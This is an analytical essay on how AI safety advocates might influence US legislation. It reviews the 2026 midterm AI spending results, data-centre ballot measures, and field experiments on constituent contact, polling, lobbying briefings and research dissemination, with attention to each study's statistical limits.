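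According to a *Fortune* tally that covered only the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either side lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, Republicans had other reasons to lose. A month before the election, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported Democrats 8 points ahead among registered voters and President Trump's approval at 30%. Democrats then won control of Congress. AI groups spent money in nine of the competitive races that *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists as decided, and Democrats won eight of the nine. The table shows five of the nine.

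| Race | AI spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
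| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican |

Democrats beat Republicans backed by Leading the Future and one backed by Public First, so a good year for Democrats explains these results at least as well as a revolt against the AI industry does. It could also explain Public First's success in Colorado.

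A campaign can also win votes and still lose the race. The comparison of neighbouring counties described earlier put the cost of an extra vote from television advertising at $125 in races for governor and $365 in presidential races. At those prices, the $4.8 million in South Carolina would have bought about 13,000 to 38,000 votes. The Republican could have gained that many and lost anyway. (White puts the AI money in that race at $4.1 million, which would have bought somewhat fewer.)

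Win rates are also poor evidence, because super PACs choose which races to enter. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

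Ohio's Senate races show how misleading a single result can be. In 2024, Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat. In 2026, the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, and he won. The industry opposed him both times, but Republicans did well nationally in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026. To measure what its money achieved, a super PAC would have to list similar races and choose at random where to spend.

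### Anger at data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These results are much better evidence of what people think about data centres than the candidate races, but they provide little evidence of how much the issue matters to voters. A person voting on a ballot measure answers one question, without having to weigh data centres against living costs or party loyalty, and each vote counts equally however much the voter cares about the subject.

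In candidate races, data centres compete with other issues for votes. EconoTimes reports an October Gallup poll in which 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Kiley and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% like them. Candidates therefore have reason to be wary of supporting such projects, but a voter can dislike an official's position and still vote for the official.

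Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. This may be true in some places, but that anger may not carry over to support for rules on frontier models. A company can satisfy a resident who objects to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity prices by building it in another state, and the models it trains there will be just as capable. Americans have also grown more worried about AI's environmental effects over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), and safety tests would not address that worry.

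The AI Policy Institute has some evidence that opposition to data centres is connected to concern about AI. When it asked people to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative included AI guardrails. The institute concludes that the opposition is mainly to data centres without rules.

But these guardrails included worker retraining and transparency as well as protections against extreme risks, so nobody can tell which part changed people's answers. Some people may have preferred a compromise to either extreme. A better test would randomly assign each person one kind of guardrail. If safety testing alone reduced support for a ban, advocates would have a reason to think that opponents of data centres could come to support a frontier AI bill.

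### Raising an issue's priority

Politicians and advocates can't control most of what puts a subject on people's minds, such as a war or a rise in prices. News coverage is easier to influence, and one large experiment measured its effect. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on the same policy area at the same time. The researchers picked two weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject, then randomly assigned the articles to one week and used the other as the control.

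The articles prompted 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the policy area over the week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. Spread evenly across seven days, that is an increase of about 9% a day, which is a large response to a few articles. The effect was similar across groups of people. Because the week was chosen at random, a surge of public interest can't have prompted the coverage.

The experiment measured what people talked about, which is not quite the same as issue priority. Someone can post about AI and still vote on petrol prices. People who post about politics also differ from most voters. The Broome County canvass did measure issue priority, and hearing an opposing argument at the door raised it, but reading a news article might not.

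An AI safety group could adapt the news experiment by offering several local outlets material for stories on a topic such as a serious AI incident that no one had a duty to report, and randomizing the week of publication. The effect might be smaller if a war or an election was dominating the news. The group should count posts and also survey residents before and after publication, asking them to rank AI against other issues. If more people talked about AI but its rank stayed the same, the coverage would have given candidates little reason to fear losing votes over AI.

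## How legislators respond to constituents

Voters can also influence legislators between elections by calling or writing to them about a bill. Interest groups often organise these contacts as a form of outside lobbying, which means influencing legislators through the public instead of meeting them directly. In two field experiments in American state legislatures, a few emails or phone calls changed a surprisingly large share of votes. But both experiments were small and concerned bills that got little attention, so an AI safety group should expect weaker effects in Congress.

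### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan ran the first experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Magee reports that Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups. (Magee describes the 120 as the whole legislature, but New Hampshire has more than 400 legislators.) The coalition's email software directed supporters to write only to legislators in the treatment group. In *Ask the expert*, Bergan (2023) reports that the emails increased support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

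Each legislator in the treatment group received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three may be a lot in New Hampshire, where a legislator represents about 3,000 people.

In the conclusion of his study, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan suspected that phone calls would work even better, as they do for turnout. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested calls on the 148 members of Michigan's legislature, using a bill that would require public schools to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the caller immediately connected them to the legislator's phone line.

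Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 of these calls over two weeks, or none. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. There was little other campaigning on the bill, although some Republicans opposed it because they thought it would promote gay rights.

Legislators assigned to get 65 calls did not respond more strongly than those assigned to get 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so even a handful of calls stands out. But the groups were too small to rule out some benefit from extra calls, or to show reliably whether some kinds of legislators respond more than others. Of the ten characteristics that Bergan and Cole checked, only party made a statistically significant difference, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for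 making ten comparisons.

*Writing Your Representatives* reports both main effects as statistically significant, but neither estimate is precise. If Bergan compared two groups of 60 and about half of the legislators supported the smoking bill, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. In Michigan, two equal groups would give a margin of about 16 points, which is larger than the estimated effect. Bergan and Cole gained precision by adjusting for how each legislator had voted on other bills, so their conclusion probably depends on that adjustment.

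Statistically significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the true effect, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance. A similar campaign is therefore likely to have an effect of less than 12 points, even in a state legislature.

### Telling legislators what their districts think

Constituents who call are rarely typical of their district. A poll represents the district better, and it can change a legislator's vote in either direction. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of polling results during a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others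 to vote as their constituents wanted.

New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each group had at most 56. Groups this small leave the size of the effect uncertain, as in the other two states. Legislators also talk to each other, and if some showed their results to colleagues in the control group, the difference between the groups would understate the poll's effect.

Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, re-analysed the data and concluded that the information had spread between legislators, and that the total effect was about twice as large as the original study reported. But a coding error had made all legislators look equally close in ideology. In a correction published in 2016, Coppock found too little evidence to say whether the information had spread. In Michigan, legislators who got dozens of calls may also have mentioned them to colleagues who got none, which could have affected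 the results.

A later attempt to inform legislators failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, built an online dashboard of constituents' opinions from a large national survey. They invited 2,346 legislators to use it in two field experiments. Despite extensive outreach, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Legislators who opened it were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

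The low rates of use suggest that few legislators seek out this kind of data. The result on accuracy is less certain. Even at the higher rate of use, only about 260 of the 2,346 legislators would have seen the dashboard, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

### Why a few calls might matter

The usual explanation is that legislators know less about their districts than they think, and treat contact from constituents as evidence of what the district wants. There is good evidence for the first claim. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians about opinion in their districts and found that, in 2012 and 2014, state politicians from both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies.

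Part of the problem may be that legislators hear from an unrepresentative group. *Preaching to the Choir* (Broockman and Ryan 2016) studied states with one senator from each party. People there said they would rather contact the senator from their own party, even for help with a missing benefit payment. In field experiments by an interest group, they were also more likely to sign a petition to that senator and to ask to call the senator's office.

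But this preference cannot explain the whole error. If Democratic legislators hear mainly from Democrats, they should overestimate support for liberal policies, yet they underestimated it.

If legislators use contact as evidence, the first few calls should matter most. A legislator who usually hears nothing about school bullying learns a lot from 22 calls but not much more from another 43. A call also shows that someone cares enough to act, which a poll usually does not, so it gives the legislator some information about constituents' priorities as well as their opinions.

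A legislator may instead take a call as a warning that somebody will be watching the vote, and learn nothing from it about the district as a whole. That would also make the first calls the most important. Nobody has separated the two explanations, and they lead to different advice. If legislators want evidence of opinion, a group could send them a good poll, but if they respond to being watched, the group would also need constituents who follow up after the vote.

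Legislators may also discount messages they disagree with. Bergan describes a survey experiment by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes in which politicians judged a hypothetical letter writer as less knowledgeable when the writer disagreed with them. In a later experiment with Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan, Bergan asked elected local officials to rate someone who had emailed them about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email rated its writer lower on understanding, sincerity, strength of feeling and how well they represented the community. These officials were also more likely to suspect that the email was a form letter.

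Summarising and citing a study made officials more likely to believe that the writer understood the issue, and did not detectably lower their other ratings. Claiming to have read a lot about the subject helped less. An AI safety group could therefore give its supporters one relevant study to describe in their own words. But the officials were rating imaginary people, so the experiment cannot show whether a citation changes votes.

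### Why the experiments disagree

The failure of the dashboard appears to contradict the other three experiments, but it differed from them in several ways.

| | New Hampshire emails | Michigan calls | New Mexico poll | Opinion dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 120 | 148 | At most 112 | 2,346 |
| Subject | Smoking at work | Bullying in schools | State spending proposals | Policies in a national survey |
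| Did legislators have to look for the information? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Votes | Votes | Votes | Knowledge of district opinion |
| Result | 20 points more support | 12 points more support | Votes closer to district opinion | No improvement |

The most important difference is probably that legislators had to open the dashboard themselves, whereas in New Mexico the researchers delivered one set of results about proposals then before the legislature. A legislator with a vote coming up has more reason to read such results than to explore a website about policies in general.

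Bergan warns that calls would presumably have less effect on a prominent and divisive issue than on bullying, which got little media coverage and on which the parties had no clear positions. A legislator who has already heard from party leaders, donors and the press learns less from one more constituent. Voters are hard to persuade near a general election for a similar reason.

The studies also measure different outcomes. A legislator could change a vote because of a poll and still misjudge district opinion on a list of issues when researchers later ask. Correcting a politician's belief may not change their position either. The Niskanen Center describes research by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, and that correcting the error does not change their opinions.

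For AI legislation, the closest match to the successful experiments is an advocacy group contacting state legislators shortly before they vote on a bill that has had little news coverage and on which the parties have not taken sides. Federal bills on frontier AI are a poorer match, especially once party leaders take positions on them.

### How many messages change an outcome

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the New Hampshire and Michigan results to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of one vote, and how much they cost. The median estimates are 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature (90% range: 6,200 to 130,000) and 2.2 million in Congress (90% range: 810,000 to 17 million). Counting the value of volunteers' time, the median costs are $440,000 and $58 million, or about $26 per message in both cases.

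These are averages over many campaigns. Nobody could be sure of winning a vote in Michigan by sending 17,000 messages, but a campaign of 170 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the result. The reasoning is roughly

chance of changing the outcome, per message = (effect on one legislator's vote ÷ number of legislators) × chance that a one-point shift changes the outcome

The effect is in percentage points, and the last term is the chance that moving one percentage point of the legislature's votes changes the result. (The post's own outline multiplies by the number of legislators, but each message reaches only one of them, so the calculation needs a division.) In the Michigan experiment, 22 calls moved a legislator by 12 points, or 0.55 points per call. If a one-point shift changes 1.6% of outcomes, then

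(0.55 ÷ 148) × 0.016 ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

The 1.6% is an illustrative value that reproduces the published result. The post estimates this term from congressional voting records and assumes weaker effects than the two experiments found.

The weakest assumption is that each message has the same effect. In Michigan, 65 calls worked no better than 22, and fewer than 22 might have worked as well. The next table varies only the number of calls needed to produce the 12-point effect.

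| Calls needed per legislator | Effect per call, in points | Messages per changed outcome in Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 2,300 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 17,000 |
| 65 | 0.18 | 50,000 |

The experiments are compatible with all three rows, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low even if the 12-point figure is correct. If the first few calls have most of the effect, a group should try to get a few constituents to call each undecided legislator before it looks for more callers in districts where it already has some.

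To get a figure for Congress, the post assumes that the state result scales with population and that it should then be doubled, because Congress attracts more messages per person and more lobbying of other kinds. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so this would give 17,000 × 34 × 2, or about 1.2 million messages. The published figure of 2.2 million seems to be based on a state about half Michigan's size.

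The doubling is a guess and may be too low. According to the post, members of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 a week now. A multiplier of 10 instead of 2 would raise the estimate from 2.2 million to 11 million messages. No experiment described here randomised constituent contact with members of Congress and measured their votes, so nobody knows which multiplier is closer to the truth.

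Changing the outcome of one vote also may not be enough to pass a law, because a bill usually has to get through committee and both chambers. While a bill is waiting for a floor vote, the useful messages are those to the few legislators who decide whether the vote takes place, and the estimate does not cover that decision.

### Why people do or do not write

A campaign also has to find people to send the messages. Contacting politicians is fairly common. *Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had done so in the past year and 40% in the past five years. The other 60% may be harder to recruit. Bergan says many people do not contact politicians because they think it is not worth it.

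Page and Ruebeck tested whether people are more willing to act when their action can lead others to act. They recruited 25,000 people online, all of whom believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. In the main experiment, they gave 8,937 Democrats the chance to email Congress through a form in the survey. They told one group that up to ten later participants would see an invitation to do the same if they sent the email. They told another group that up to ten people would learn of their email only after making their own decision. A control group heard nothing about other participants.

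About a third of the control group emailed Congress. The chance to invite others raised that share by 16 percentage points. The share also rose by 13 points in the group that could not influence anyone, so most of the increase came from knowing that others would find out, which fits the experiments on social pressure and voting. The chance to influence someone added the remaining 3 points.

The invitations also made later participants more likely to email Congress, by 5.8 percentage points among those who leaned Democratic and 2.1 points among those who leaned Republican. Democrats were 27% more likely to invite other liberals than conservatives, even though most said that a bipartisan movement would be more effective. These Democrats correctly expected invitations to have less effect on conservatives, and Page and Ruebeck found no sign that they disliked working with conservatives.

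An AI safety group could copy the method cheaply by asking each supporter who contacts a legislator to tell a few friends about it and invite them to do the same. But supporters would probably recruit people from their own party if left to choose, so a group that needs Republican votes should recruit Republican constituents directly. Republican constituents are also more willing to contact a Republican legislator.

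### Letters written by AI

AI can save people most of the time it takes to write a letter. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters differently. In 2020, they sent emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including gun control, reproductive rights and education. People wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the others. The researchers randomly varied which kind each legislator received. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that the response rates differed by only 2 percentage points overall, and not at all on three of the issues.

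A reply does not show that a letter influenced anyone, since an office can answer politely and then ignore the message. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to reveal now that an AI wrote a letter. But legislators in 2020 had little reason to suspect that a machine had written to them. They have more reason now, and may discount letters in general even if they can't identify the AI-written ones. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study such wider consequences in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*.

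If letters cost less to produce, all letters could become less informative. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), leading theories hold that legislators respond to the volume of messages because producing many of them is costly, so a large volume indicates that constituents care. Technology had already lowered that cost before language models existed.

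An invented example shows how much information could disappear. Suppose a legislator starts out thinking it equally likely that her district cares about an AI bill or does not. If letters take effort, she would get 20 of them with a probability of 60% if the district cares and 10% if it does not. Once 20 letters arrive, the probability that the district cares is

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

Now suppose that any group can produce 20 letters in minutes, so they arrive with a probability of 95% if the district cares and 90% if it does not. The same 20 letters now imply a probability of

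0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The letters have become almost worthless as evidence, even if every one is persuasive and well written. The first group to use AI might still gain an advantage, but would lose it as others did the same.

Personal wording would lose its value in the same way. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a survey in which senior congressional staff said that individual messages influence them more than form letters, and that in-person visits influence them more than either. Staff may exaggerate how much they listen to constituents, but the ranking is plausible because a visit takes more effort than a form letter. AI can write a different letter for every supporter at almost no cost, so individual wording no longer shows that the sender made an effort.

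An AI safety group would do better to use AI to help supporters prepare for a call or a meeting, which still takes them some time. It could also commission a poll of each district and deliver the results just before a vote, as in the New Mexico experiment. A poll of randomly chosen residents remains just as informative when AI makes letters easy to write, although legislators may distrust one paid for by an advocacy group. Hiring an independent pollster and publishing the full questions would make the results easier to believe.

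## How legislators respond to lobbyists and experts

An advocacy group can also approach legislators directly through meetings, briefings and expert information, which is called inside lobbying. Experiments suggest that information can get sympathetic legislators to support a bill publicly, but that it works less well when a lobbyist delivers it. Nearly all of these experiments used bills that were already written, so they provide little evidence about lobbyists' influence on what goes into a bill.

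### Emails about AI policy

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the closest experiment to AI safety lobbying. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied each email's content and its framing of AI. The email contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank and a link to its website. It presented AI as an issue of either ethics or economic and international competition. One story was about US-China rivalry, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

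The emails invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, so stories worked about as well as expertise. Legislators of both parties responded equally to emails about competition and to emails about ethics.

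These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices would have engaged anyway, stories would have raised that to only 6.7%. Some of the gain may come from the links, since a story or a fact sheet is more tempting to click than an organisation's website. A click shows only that someone in the office was curious, and the experiment did not measure votes or positions on any bill.

The study also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the same emails would probably get less engagement today. Schiff and Schiff report that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, which suggests that the emails worked partly because the subject was new. Many more groups now compete for legislators' attention, and *How new issues become polarized* reports that AI lobbying became more coordinated as openings for bipartisan bills narrowed.

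The finding about stories is probably more reliable, because research on other subjects has produced similar results. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes a study in which policymakers rated how likely they were to use a policy brief. The average rating was between 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5 whether the brief relied on data or on a story. An AI safety group can therefore use either data or a story, depending on which it has better material for.

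### A briefing from a legislative staffer

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, measured whether legislators cosponsored a bill, which means publicly signing on as a supporter and is closer to a vote. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a Southern state's legislature, briefed 76 members of the lower house one at a time. Each briefing covered four bills that Zelizer had picked at random for that legislator from a list of 16 about veterans. The staffer explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost, and made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

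*Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer's dissertation, reports that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 9.6). The effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have heard of, as for bills that did not, so the briefings did more than alert legislators to bills they had overlooked.

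One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefing was critical of the bill. About 93% of legislators who had not heard the briefing voted for the bill, compared with 76% of those who had. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill picked out afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators were listening to the content of the briefing.

The briefings mainly affected legislators who already tended to support the bill's sponsor, judging by how often they had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average level of past support, briefings raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. They made little difference among those with low past support. This looks more like mobilisation than persuasion, and it suggests that an AI safety group should first brief sympathetic legislators who have not yet signed on to its bill.

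The legislators seem to have been short of information on veterans' issues, so the staffer's briefing had something to add. The legislature had few staff and had abolished its committee on veterans, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. After the committee closed, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as Obamacare.

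### The same information from a lobbyist

The following year, the researchers returned to the same legislature with 16 veterans bills to test whether it matters who gives the briefing (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). They randomly assigned some legislators to be briefed by a caucus staffer and others by a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there. Both gave the same information face to face.

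The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, where a private college's lobbyist and the president of a colleges' trade association emailed legislators about education funding. They asked legislators to tweet their support, because legislators don't cosponsor or vote on individual budget items. The college's lobbyist sent this request to everyone but sent a one-page research report only to the treatment group. The trade association did not contact its control group.

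| Subject and year | Who provided the information | Support in control group | Support in treatment group | Adjusted effect, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, 2016 | Citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Veterans, 2016 | Caucus staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| Education, 2016 | College lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| Education, 2017 | College lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
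| Education, 2018 | Trade association president | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The treatment group had 96 legislators, so it could have produced no tweets even if the true rate of tweeting was as high as about 3%.

Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for the staffer's influence is weaker than the raw 10-point gain suggests. By chance, the staffer's briefings included two popular bills too often, and adjusting for this cut the gain to 4.0 points, which is not statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is still believable because it is close to the effect Zelizer found a year earlier.

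The gap between the staffer and the advocate is about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7, so the experiment does not prove that legislators trusted the staffer more. It does show that the advocate probably did not match the 5-point gain from the earlier briefings.

### Why one briefing might work and another fail

Trust is the most plausible explanation. Camp and colleagues discuss theories of lobbying in which legislators discount advice from people whose goals differ widely from their own. A college lobbyist would say a grant programme needs more money whether or not it did, so a legislator learns little from the claim. A staffer who works for members of both parties and points out badly drafted bills has less reason to exaggerate.

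Other explanations account for only some of the results. In the Northern state, many legislators may never have read the emails, although several offices replied. But the citizen advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and still had no detectable effect. Tweets may be a poor measure of support, but he had no detectable effect on cosponsorship either. The Northern legislature also had far more staff, and dozens of colleges were already lobbying it on student aid in 2018, whereas nobody else was lobbying on the veterans bills.

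The setting may matter as well. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. It invited one group to meet at a restaurant, asked another for a meeting in their offices and left the third alone. The lobbyist asked everyone in the first two groups to support a state policy on social media. According to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, support for the policy was more than 25 percentage points higher among legislators lobbied over a meal than in either of the other groups.

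Camp and colleagues put the effect of the same study at 12 points. This would be consistent with the 25-point figure if 12 is the average effect across all legislators assigned to be lobbied and 25 is the effect on those actually reached. Either effect would be large, but the true effect is probably smaller because California has only 120 legislators, which left about 40 in each experimental group. As with Zelizer's briefings, the meals worked best on legislators who already leaned toward the lobbying group's position.

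Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alan Yan that compared phone calls from lobbyists and constituents. A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

For an AI safety group, these results are a reason to give its research to people legislators already trust, such as a legislature's nonpartisan research office or the staff of a bipartisan caucus. The group would lose control of the message, because those staff would also report the bill's flaws. But their willingness to report flaws probably helps make them convincing.

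### Whether donors get better access

A group can't brief anyone who refuses to meet it. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether campaign donors get meetings more easily. In the summer of 2013, the liberal organisation CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 members of the US House, asking for meetings with groups of roughly a dozen CREDO members who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO described them as donors in 64 randomly chosen requests and as constituents in the other 127. It never said that they had donated to the particular legislator.

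| Who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff member, or the member of Congress | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The difference in seniority is unlikely to be due to chance, but only eight donor groups and three constituent groups met a member of Congress or a chief of staff, so the fivefold difference in rates is a rough estimate.

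The experiment could not show whether better access led to more support. Only nine of the 191 legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and several of the nine had never replied to the request. An AI safety group with donors among its supporters could mention them in its meeting requests, and might then see a chief of staff instead of a junior aide. But some supporters might dislike the group using an advantage that most constituents don't have.

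### Officials who act on research

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from local government in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, they invited randomly chosen mayors to a session at a convention of municipalities about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. Mayors who attended received a printed summary.

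Learning about the research made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, which implies that about 30% would have used them anyway. The researchers measured the outcome 15 to 24 months later, so the effect was on lasting policy rather than on what mayors said after a talk.

The Brazilian result is a better guide to decisions that one official can make alone, such as whether a state agency asks for safety tests before it buys an AI system, than to laws that would license AI developers. A mayor can start sending letters without winning a vote, and few people object to a cheap way of collecting taxes that are already due, whereas a licensing law needs a majority and has wealthy opponents.

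*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* reports that researchers emailed fact sheets to randomly chosen US state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. These legislators published 24% more social media posts that used research language about the disease. The increase doesn't show which policies they supported, because legislators can cite research to attack a policy as well as to defend it.

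*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that pairs researchers with congressional offices. In its pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people. A later randomised trial found that the programme affected how policymakers used research in legislation. This is encouraging for AI safety groups that can lend technical experts, because it shows that outsiders can influence the content of federal bills. The trial did not show that the bills were more likely to pass.

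### Drafting, agendas and committee chairs

Lobbyists may have most of their influence before the stage that Zelizer, Camp and colleagues studied. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that access is valuable mainly because it lets groups influence how legislators draft a bill and how a committee amends it. By the time the college lobbyist sent out the research report, the budget's text was largely final and on its way to the floor.

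The experiments also left out some of the most powerful legislators. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders, so the researchers could not assign any of them to the control group and dropped them from the experiment. The trade association's experiment excluded party leaders and the heads of key committees. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary members and provide little evidence about the legislators whom lobbyists consider most important.

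Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff see lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist but lack the time and staff to act. A lobbyist who drafts a clause, answers technical questions and finds witnesses makes it easier for an ally to work on that bill instead of another. If they are right, lobbying can work without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that counts how many legislators change position would miss its effect. The theory fits the finding that briefings and dinners mostly influenced sympathetic legislators.

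It also seems to suit AI legislation. A sponsor who wants developers to report serious incidents has to define an incident, decide which models the law covers and set a deadline. Few legislative offices have staff who can do this well, and a poor definition could make the law useless even if it passed by a wide margin.

The case for concentrating on committee chairs and party leaders is partly arithmetical. If a bill needs only one vote,

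chance of passing = chance that leaders schedule a vote × chance of winning it

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leaders will schedule a vote on an AI bill, and a 60% chance that the bill would pass if they did. Its overall chance of passing is 6%. If a lobbyist raises the chance of a vote to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 12%. If the lobbyist instead persuades enough ordinary members to make the bill certain to win a vote, the overall chance rises only to 10%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a vote can easily be low, as it seems to have been for the AI bills that stalled between committee and the House floor.

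A group that wins over one well-informed committee member may also gain several votes. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes research by Christian Fong, who found that when legislators joined a new committee in the middle of a term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's bills. Zelizer likewise found that legislators who shared an office with someone the staffer had briefed became more likely to cosponsor the bill.

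This evidence does not prove that lobbyists change bills or agendas. A committee chair who works closely with a group may have wanted the same bill all along. A lobbyist's wording in a law is not proof either, since the sponsor might have written something similar without help.

An AI safety group could test its influence on drafting with a version of Zelizer's design. Suppose 30 state legislators have agreed to sponsor AI bills, and the group has written ten optional provisions, such as protection for whistleblowers. For each sponsor, the group would choose five provisions at random, offer finished text and technical help with them, and later check which of the ten appeared in the bill. That gives 150 cases with help and 150 without. If sponsors would include 10% of the provisions anyway, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The main danger is that the comparison would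 overstate how much the group had added, because a sponsor with room for only two provisions might include one the group offered in place of another on its list.

Agenda-setting is harder to test because there are fewer people to assign. The 50 states have 99 legislative chambers. A group could randomly choose half of them and offer the chair of the relevant committee in each one regular briefings and help with hearings. It would then count how many committees in each half held a hearing on an AI safety bill. If 20% would have done so anyway, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, so one session could reveal only a very large effect. Trust between a lobbyist and a chair can also take years to develop, so the group would need to keep the same assignment for several sessions, and some chairs would leave in the meantime.

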